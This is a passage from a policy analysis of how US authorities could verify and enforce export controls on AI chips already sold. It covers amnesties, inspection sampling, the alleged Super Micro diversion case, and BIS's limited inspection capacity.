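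According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, BIS has already let "bona fide" data center operators keep using, storing and servicing the AI chips they had until further notice, as long as they otherwise follow the rules. This relief was part of its May 2026 guidance on sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS didn't define "bona fide". It referred companies to the voluntary disclosure process but didn't require operators to list their chips in return for the relief, whereas the Libya rule required more. The November 2026 rule, with its 90-day licensing deadline, is closer to a compulsory declaration, but only for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

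Some evidence suggests that stronger incentives increase disclosure. BIS reported that in the year after it announced its current policies, significant disclosures rose by nearly 30% and useful tips from industry by nearly 20%. These figures cover all kinds of exports, and the increases may partly reflect the many new export controls of that period. The share of violators who came forward is also unknown, because nobody knows how many violators there were.

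### How many gun owners complied

Firearms offer the best-measured examples of governments asking people to declare or surrender things they already own. The results were mostly poor.

| Program | What owners could do | Number declared or surrendered | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, deadline January 2014 | Register assault weapons | About 50,000 | About 350,000 | 14% |
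| New York, deadline April 2014 | Register assault weapons | 44,485 | About 1 million | 4% |
| United States, deadline May 2023 | Register guns with stabilizing braces, with the usual tax waived | 255,162 applications | About 3 million | 9% |
| Australia, amnesty in 2017 | Hand in or register illegal guns without penalty | 57,324 | About 260,000 | 22% |
| New Zealand, buyback in 2019 | Sell newly banned guns to the government | About 56,000 | Up to 170,000 | 33% or more |

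The counts of guns registered or handed in are much more reliable than the estimates of how many people owned. The estimates for Connecticut and New York came from people in the gun industry, many of whom opposed the laws. Owners could sometimes comply without registering, for example by removing a brace or selling a rifle in another state. In New Zealand, the government had no register of most of the guns it banned, so nobody could tell whether the buyback had collected most of them or only a third.

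The amnesty and the buyback did better than the registration deadlines, but the programs differed in too many other ways to show that leniency or money was the reason. For example, New Zealand's buyback followed a mass shooting and came with a ban, so an owner who declined to sell had an illegal gun.

Large companies would probably comply with a chip declaration far more often than these gun owners did. Many American gun owners objected to registration on principle or feared that confiscation would follow. A cloud company answers to regulators, auditors and shareholders, and it needs to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. Unlike hiding a gun in a closet, hiding an AI chip by leaving it unused would also cost the owner money, because the chip would earn nothing and lose value every year.

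Declarations would still cover most computing capacity even if small chip owners complied at the same rates as gun owners. Suppose the seven largest owners declared everything, Chinese companies and smugglers declared nothing, and the remaining owners, who hold 14% of capacity, complied at a rate between the 4% of gun owners in New York and the 33% in New Zealand. Declarations would then cover between 79% and 83% of capacity.

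The missing fifth would include most of the chips that matter for export enforcement. The comparison with guns may be too optimistic here, because police in Connecticut can search a house with a warrant, but US officials can't search a data center in Shenzhen.

### Checking that a declaration is complete

A regulator can look for missing chips by comparing what manufacturers made with what owners declared:

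unexplained chips = chips made − (declared + unsold + destroyed)

Suppose a manufacturer has made 1,000,000 chips of one model. Owners declare 930,000, sellers still have 20,000 in stock, and recyclers have certified the destruction of 10,000. That leaves 40,000 chips unaccounted for.

The comparison is much more useful with serial numbers than with totals. Serial numbers show which 40,000 chips are missing, and sales records show who last bought them. Serial numbers also reveal when two owners have declared the same chip or an owner has invented one. Totals show only that a gap exists, and outside estimates of production aren't accurate enough to show even that.

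Megaspeed is a real example on a smaller scale. Comparing its imports with what inspectors found identified Megaspeed as the company that had to explain 50,000 missing chips, though it couldn't reveal where the chips were.

Avellar and Grunewald propose testing the paperwork by following a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data center. An auditor would compare the license, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse records for each shipment, and language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald warn that documents can be forged. Exporters can generally discard their records after five years, so a government planning to require owners to declare their chips should first order sellers to preserve the records they still have.

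The next step is to check whether the declared chips exist. If a share *p* of them is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 300 checks all find the chip in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an inspector who makes 300 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

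| Share of declared chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Checking about 300 chips is enough whether owners have declared 100,000 or 10 million. The inspector has to pick the serial numbers at random from the whole list, because checking 300 chips in one building tests only that building.

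Even a small percentage of a large stock can be a lot of chips. If 0.1% of 10 million chips are missing, that is 10,000, enough to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B in under four months. A sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including a missing one.

Inspectors can find missing chips with fewer checks if they sample each owner separately. Suppose a reseller declares 5,000 chips but has sent 2,400 of them to China. Five random checks at that reseller would have a 96% chance of finding a missing chip. If inspectors sampled from a worldwide list of 10 million chips instead, they would need about 12,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding one of those 2,400. It therefore makes sense to check a few chips at every risky owner and fewer at owners with good records. Inspectors could do this in person, by video or by having the chip answer a remote query.

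None of these checks can find a chip that nobody declared. If a company has 10,000 chips and accurately declares 8,000 of them, every declared chip will be where it should be. In the formula, *p* is zero, so the chance of finding that a declared chip is missing is zero however many the inspector checks.

To find undeclared chips at a known site, the inspector has to pick racks at random and check whether every chip in them is on the list. Financial auditors do the same with a warehouse's stock, as well as checking that the listed items are there. If the undeclared chips are in another building, the inspector needs sales records, customs data or someone who knows about them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective.

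### First inventories under nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem with countries that already had nuclear material when they accepted inspections. Each country declares a first inventory, and the agency has to decide whether that inventory is complete.

South Africa submitted its inventory in 1991, and IAEA inspectors compared it with years of operating records from the plants that had enriched its uranium. In March 1993 the government revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the inspection system. It then gave the inspectors more access, and later that year the IAEA reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. The check took about two years, even though the government cooperated.

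North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium in 1992 and said it had separated the material in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA analyzed samples and found signs of several operations over a longer period, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

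Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program shows the risk of relying on declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect the program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it focused on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similarly broad approach for chips.

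*OHGOOD* cites Baker's analysis of how inspectors might use methods from nuclear arms control to verify accounts of AI chips. Some methods would transfer better than others. Plutonium contains evidence of when it was separated, and waste can show how much a plant produced, but an empty rack gives no comparable evidence of how many H100s it used to hold. Chips do have serial numbers, however, which plutonium does not. Chip inspectors would therefore depend more on manufacturers' records and less on physical evidence at the site.

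Nuclear inspections also differ because countries accept them by treaty, and refusal has diplomatic consequences. No treaty lets inspectors count the GPUs in a private data center in Malaysia, so the United States would have to bargain with the owner or the Malaysian government.

### Does leniency reward diversion?

An owner who cares only about money will confess if that costs less than the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose a smuggler who is caught loses the chips and pays a fine of twice their value, losing three times their value in total. The table shows how likely getting caught would have to be for each offer to be worth accepting.

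| Offer to someone who confesses | Cost, as a multiple of the chips' value | Chance of getting caught that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Half the fine, and gives up the chips | 2 | Above 67% |
| Half the fine, but keeps the chips | 1 | Above 33% |
| No fine, but gives up the chips | 1 | Above 33% |
| No fine, and sells the chips to the government at half their value | 0.5 | Above 17% |
| No fine, and keeps the chips | 0 | Any chance |

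Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of chip smuggling is detected, and the chance of being punished is probably lower. At 25%, only the two most generous offers would work. The calculation leaves out the possibility of prison. That possibility makes getting caught worse, but it also makes confessing riskier if prosecutors can still bring charges.

Supporters of leniency can argue that waiving a fine loses little if nobody would have collected it, and that investigators no longer have to look for a chip once it is declared. Smuggling also usually takes several participants, such as a broker, a shell company and a data center, so one participant's confession in exchange for leniency could help prosecutors reach the rest. The US Justice Department uses this approach against price-fixing, where only the first company to confess receives full immunity. After the department made the terms clearer and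 more generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

Critics can reply that the same deal legalizes smuggled chips. A company that obeyed the rules and went without H100s would see its rival keep smuggled ones. Smugglers might also buy more chips because they expect another amnesty in a few years.

A government can get more owners to come forward, while offering them less in return, by making detection more likely. The US tax authority ran a disclosure program for hidden foreign accounts from 2009 to 2018. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to hand over information on about 4,450 accounts, which gave other account holders reason to fear they would be next. About 56,000 taxpayers eventually came forward and paid $11.1 billion, although most faced a substantial penalty on top of the tax they owed. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600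 in 2017.

Manufacturers' serial numbers and resellers' invoices could serve the same purpose as the bank's records. If BIS obtained them first and announced that it was comparing them with owners' declarations, the risk of being caught would give a reseller in Singapore a stronger reason to confess than any discount on the fine. The comparison with the tax program is limited, though, because American taxpayers lived where the government could prosecute them. A company in Shenzhen has much less to fear from BIS, and Chinese authorities might punish it for cooperating.

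The Libya rule suggests a reasonable compromise for chips outside China. People who didn't know their chips were diverted could keep them for permitted uses if they declared the chips and explained where they came from. Those who arranged the diversion would still be penalized, though perhaps less severely. To discourage last-minute smuggling, BIS could limit the offer to chips that manufacturers shipped before the amnesty was announced, and use serial numbers to check. Someone could still divert an older chip after the announcement, so the holder would also need an invoice or shipping record from before that date.

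## What can enforcement do before tracking covers most chips?

Investigators can find large diversions without any tracking system, but they can't check most chips. BIS had about 25 export control officers abroad in 2026. If they devoted a quarter of their visits to AI chips, they could physically check fewer than 2% of the AI chips outside the United States and China each year. Trade records, loans and tips have helped investigators find far more diverted chips than random checks could, mostly by leading them to a few large buyers.

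### Four methods that need no tracking

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check a chip's location without any signal from the chip. BIS could use these methods itself or leave them to private auditors, though the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's. The cost of a visit is an estimate, explained later in this section.

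| Method | Main cost | Rated effectiveness | How a holder could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Staff time | Low | Forge papers or hide who owns the buyer |
| On-site inspection | Roughly $10,000 a visit | High | Show replicas or swap serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Cameras and staff time, but no travel | Medium | Stage the scene or fake the video |
| Request to return a named chip | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | High | Send a replica, or fly the chip back in time |

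In document tracing, an auditor first compares the license with the export filing, invoice, purchase order and buyer's end-use statement to see whether the names, quantities and destinations agree. The auditor then compares those papers with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Certifiers of sustainable goods trace products through a supply chain in a similar way. An exporter's compliance staff can also do this, and BIS already has the authority to, although Avellar and Grunewald couldn't establish how systematically it does so.

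The method would mostly confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to banned customers. It wouldn't cover indirect sales, through which most smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

An on-site inspection goes further because someone looks at the machines:

1. The owner sends the license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
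2. The inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records.
3. They photograph the machines and the matching inventory entries, with the time and place embedded in each image.
4. They report any discrepancies and recommend whether BIS should investigate.

Even without a list of serial numbers, inspectors can check whether a company has room for the chips it bought. If sales records show that it bought 10,000 chips and its only data center has room for 1,000, the company needs to explain where the other 9,000 are.

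### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in New York filed an indictment on March 17, 2026 that describes how a smuggler might beat an inspection. It became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw was a senior vice president and board member at Super Micro, and Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan. The company is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

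Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia repeatedly ordered servers containing Nvidia chips, supposedly for its own use (Fortune, 2026). The servers went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, where a logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Dive.

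The buyer then had to account for servers it no longer had. The indictment alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance team, and prepared them again when the Commerce Department planned a visit. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then moved between the real servers' boxes and the replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

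If the allegations are true, the scheme was designed to fool inspectors who had access to the site and a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, look for tampering with labels, and make sure that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a few servers of the inspector's choice and have the chips prove their identity with their secret keys, which a replica can't do. This test doesn't require a location check or an internet connection, but the chip needs a usable key and software that can use it. Hopper chips have both, at least in their secure mode.

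Fortune notes that the case resembles an earlier one, in which Super Micro equipment reached Iran about 20 years before. The company set up an export control program before the government brought charges, and according to the sentencing memo, the fines were enough to deter others. Such a program gives limited protection if a senior executive is among those evading it.

### Inspection by video

For a video inspection, the owner can install fixed cameras that an auditor watches remotely, or staff can carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go. The IAEA uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed fixed cameras at missile-engine test stands.

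During a walkthrough, the auditor might ask someone to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. These requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live video. They are less reliable against software that can generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald also want the auditor to control the encrypted connection and each camera to have a cryptographic certificate. Fixed cameras should be in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

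None of these measures would reveal a well-made dummy server. In the scheme prosecutors describe, a camera would have shown physical racks, labels and serial numbers. Video is more useful for showing that a building is empty, or for checking on a site that inspectors have already visited in person.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. An owner who missed the deadline would face an investigation or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald trace the idea to a 2023 CNAS report on chip smuggling.

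The burden on an honest owner would be small if requests were rare. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. Removing a chip from Nvidia's newest rack systems would be more disruptive because several chips share a board, and the others would go out of service too.

The government would need to prepare more. BIS would have to know where each chip was supposed to be, and diplomatic posts would need secure storage and people who could recognize a chip with a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

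A smuggler could meet the 48-hour deadline for a single chip, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Requiring a major courier would help, because its records show where it collected the package, but the smuggler could carry the chip across the border before calling the courier. Requesting several chips at once would make the deadline harder to meet. A smuggler who had sent 2,400 chips to China might retrieve one, but would find it much harder to retrieve 50 from servers that other companies were using.

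### CSET's comparison

CSET's researchers are more skeptical of mail-in and video inspections. They reviewed five kinds of method: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, delay-based checks, and location estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the location is precise enough to use, the holder can't easily fake it, and the regulator can run the check again later. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some also weren't verifiable or accurate enough.

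Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about mailed chips, giving return requests their highest rating for effectiveness. The disagreement seems to come from their different standards. CSET asks whether a method is secure enough to serve as a main verification system, while Avellar and Grunewald think a method is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. By their standard, a return request can be useful even if a determined smuggler sometimes evades it.

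CSET then compared the two methods that qualified by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

That result is strong, though less strong than the number of scenarios suggests, because they are all variations on one model. A mistake in how the model represents smuggling could affect all of them. But a simple cost comparison also supports the result. At the cost per visit estimated below, physically checking every chip outside the United States and China once would cost about $180 million, while the highest published estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year.

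Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of the delay-based check at about 20 miles at best, which might identify a city but not a building. CSET thinks advocates have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommends letting companies try different methods at first, having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and using inspections to follow up on leads.

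### Does the result hold for chips already sold?

Feldgoise stated the result for diverted chips in general and gave no separate figure for chips sold before a mandate. The result applies to an older chip only if its owner has installed an update that lets the chip respond.

Suppose a reseller bought 1,000 H100s in 2024, kept 600 and sent 400 to China. If nobody has updated the chips, none of them will reply to a landmark server, so the server can't be used to distinguish the two groups. An inspector who visits will find 600 chips and see that 400 are missing. If the reseller then has to update its chips, the 600 can reply, and the missing 400 can be identified by their lack of reply at almost no cost.

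Inspections are therefore the better tool for most of the old stock today, because delay-based checks, though cheaper, don't work on it yet. Delay-based checks would become the better tool as owners of Hopper and Blackwell chips installed the update. Inspectors would still have to visit owners who refused the update or whose older chips couldn't prove their identity.

### Chips found without a mandate

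Outsiders have found some chips that their holders probably wanted to keep hidden. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, published an analysis of more than 12,000 GPUs whose monitoring systems were open to the public internet. Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell model that US rules bar from China, at Chinese internet addresses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the addresses belonged to a state-owned telecommunications company, and Lava couldn't determine the chips' exact physical location.

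Lava warned that an internet address does not prove location, because a proxy or private network could relay traffic through China from somewhere else (quoted in Crawford). The 32 chips would fill only four standard servers. They are also weak evidence of how common such chips are, since the scan could detect only machines whose operators had left their monitoring exposed. An operator that learns of the scan can hide its monitoring in minutes. But the scan needed no firmware, inspector or cooperation from the owner, and BIS could repeat it regularly.

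Purchasing records cover earlier sales. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report for the data company WireScreen, traces the armed forces' purchases through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The procurement network included 374 companies. The chips were A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s, all from the generations that make up the older untracked stock. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China until the rules tightened in 2023, so some of those may have arrived lawfully.

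Trade records can link exporters to recipients. Crawford cites a New York Times analysis showing that Aivres, a US server company, exported billions of dollars' worth of technology to Southeast Asia, some of it to the cloud companies Megaspeed and Aolani, which both serve Chinese customers. Kondi's study used similar data to identify 50 shipments. Such records show where goods crossed a border but often omit the chip model.

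Loans leave evidence too, because a company that borrows against its servers has to describe them to the lender. In November 2026 a $14 million loan helped connect Blackwell racks in a Chinese data center to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive (Haslam, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*). Bloomberg traced one rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). Investigators could start with Gigabyte, which should know who bought the rack.

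Reuters examined separate Chinese financing records that value up to 764 servers and computing modules at $270 million, or about $350,000 each. Eight B200s alone would cost about $300,000, so the price is consistent with servers full of restricted chips. The match is weak evidence, because the records don't name the processors and other equipment could cost as much.

BIS also relies on tips from industry, companies that report their own violations, intelligence and its own visits abroad. Smugglers can't keep their business entirely secret because they have to find customers. In late 2026 a Chinese reseller was offering Russian buyers B300 servers that it said were in Malaysia and ready to ship (Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*). Anyone who receives such an offer can report it to BIS, though the seller may not have the servers it advertises.

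These sources differ widely in how much they find. Lava's scan found 32 chips, and Kondi's first two routes found about 500. According to Epoch AI, indictments and investigative reporting together point to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips.

### How much BIS can inspect

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal year 2026 and has requested $450 million for 2027 (Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles). The request covers 1,077 positions, according to ST&R, a trade law firm. They include 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, 57 people to generate leads and support prosecutions, and 38 engineers.

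Inspections abroad depend most on export control officers. BIS had 12 in mid-2025 and wanted 30 (Axios, 2025). According to another Mondaq article, the 2027 request would raise the number from 25 to more than 65. The article puts the combined cost of the new officers and agents at $151.9 million, or about $460,000 for each of the 330 positions.

BIS does not appear to publish a separate count of AI chip inspections, so this estimate starts from the number of officers. If 25 officers each made one visit a week for 45 weeks a year, they would make 1,125 visits. That is the same order of magnitude as the thousand or more checks a year that BIS has reported in the past for goods of all kinds. At $460,000 per officer, each visit would cost about $10,000.

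Suppose also that a quarter of the visits are for AI chips, and that on each of those the officer checks 300 chips (about 38 eight-chip servers), which takes a full day. About 18% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China. If the same share applies to the roughly 30 million chips delivered by September 2026, about 5.4 million of them are outside those two countries.

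| | 25 officers | 65 officers |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year, for all goods | 1,125 | 2,925 |
| Visits for AI chips | 281 | 731 |
| Chips checked | 84,000 | 219,000 |
| Share of the 5.4 million | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The 25 officers would need 16 years to check every chip once, even if they did nothing else. The number of chips in the world grew by about half in the first nine months of 2026, and growth at that pace would cancel out the benefit of hiring the extra 40 officers in a little under two years.

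The estimate leaves out China, where BIS can't visit a private data center without the Chinese government's cooperation. It also assumes officers choose chips at random, which would be a poor use of their time.

Higher penalties can partly make up for having few inspections. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that penalties for export violations had been "anemic" before the Trump administration (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). But a larger fine deters only people who think the United States can collect it. BIS's new emphasis on enforcement has also come with less contact with industry, according to Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*. That could weaken enforcement if companies become less willing to send BIS the tips it depends on.

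An earlier forecast shows how much smuggling this level of effort might miss. CNAS (2023) simulated large-scale smuggling, assuming BIS's funding stayed roughly the same, and estimated that anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips would be smuggled each year. Epoch AI's later median estimate for 2024 and 2025 averages 233,000 a year, in the upper part of that range.

### Large holdings first

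With so few inspectors, it is best to check owners who have many powerful chips and some reason to hide them. Two cases account for most of the known diversion, so missing one large buyer could matter more than missing hundreds of small ones. Chip generation also matters, because a Blackwell has about eight times the computing capacity of an A100.

BIS could start by searching sales records for large recent orders by new companies, especially those that bought through resellers and have no obvious customers of their own. It could then compare each order's size with the power available at the buyer's data center before sending inspectors. On site, they would need to check only about 60 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of catching an owner who is missing one in 20. They could use the time saved to authenticate some of the chips. If the 281 visits all went to different sites with 5,000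 chips each, they would cover a quarter of the chips outside the United States and China.

The November 2026 rule applies the same approach by country, requiring licenses for sales to and within five places where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS hasn't published its evidence for each country or explained how it will measure success. Smugglers can also get around a focus on known risks by splitting their orders or moving to a country that isn't on the list. Choosing about a tenth of visits at random would make this riskier for them.

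### Or only new supply?

Others could reasonably argue that BIS should spend its money on future shipments rather than old chips. Finding a chip in Shanghai doesn't bring it back, and nothing suggests that anyone has recovered the 32 that Lava found. New chips are easier to control because Nvidia can still refuse the order, and BIS can refuse a license or attach conditions to it. US authorities can also hide trackers in a suspicious shipment before it leaves, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) says they have done this with chips from several manufacturers. At recent growth rates, chips sold after today will provide most of the world's computing capacity within a year.

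Feldgoise's description of BIS's aim supports part of this argument. He told Tavenner that the agency wants to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion, not to recover chips.

Nvidia has added staff for this work, including a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. But Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Even if he is right, controls at the point of sale will miss buyers who deceive the seller, and investigators may discover the deception only by looking for the chips afterward.

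The argument for focusing on new supply is therefore convincing for old chips already in China. The main reason to look for those is to learn who supplied them and stop that company from buying more. The argument is much less convincing for chips in Malaysia or Singapore that could still be diverted. If the B300s on offer to Russian buyers exist, they are old supply because Nvidia has already delivered them, but an inspector could still reach them before they leave Malaysia.
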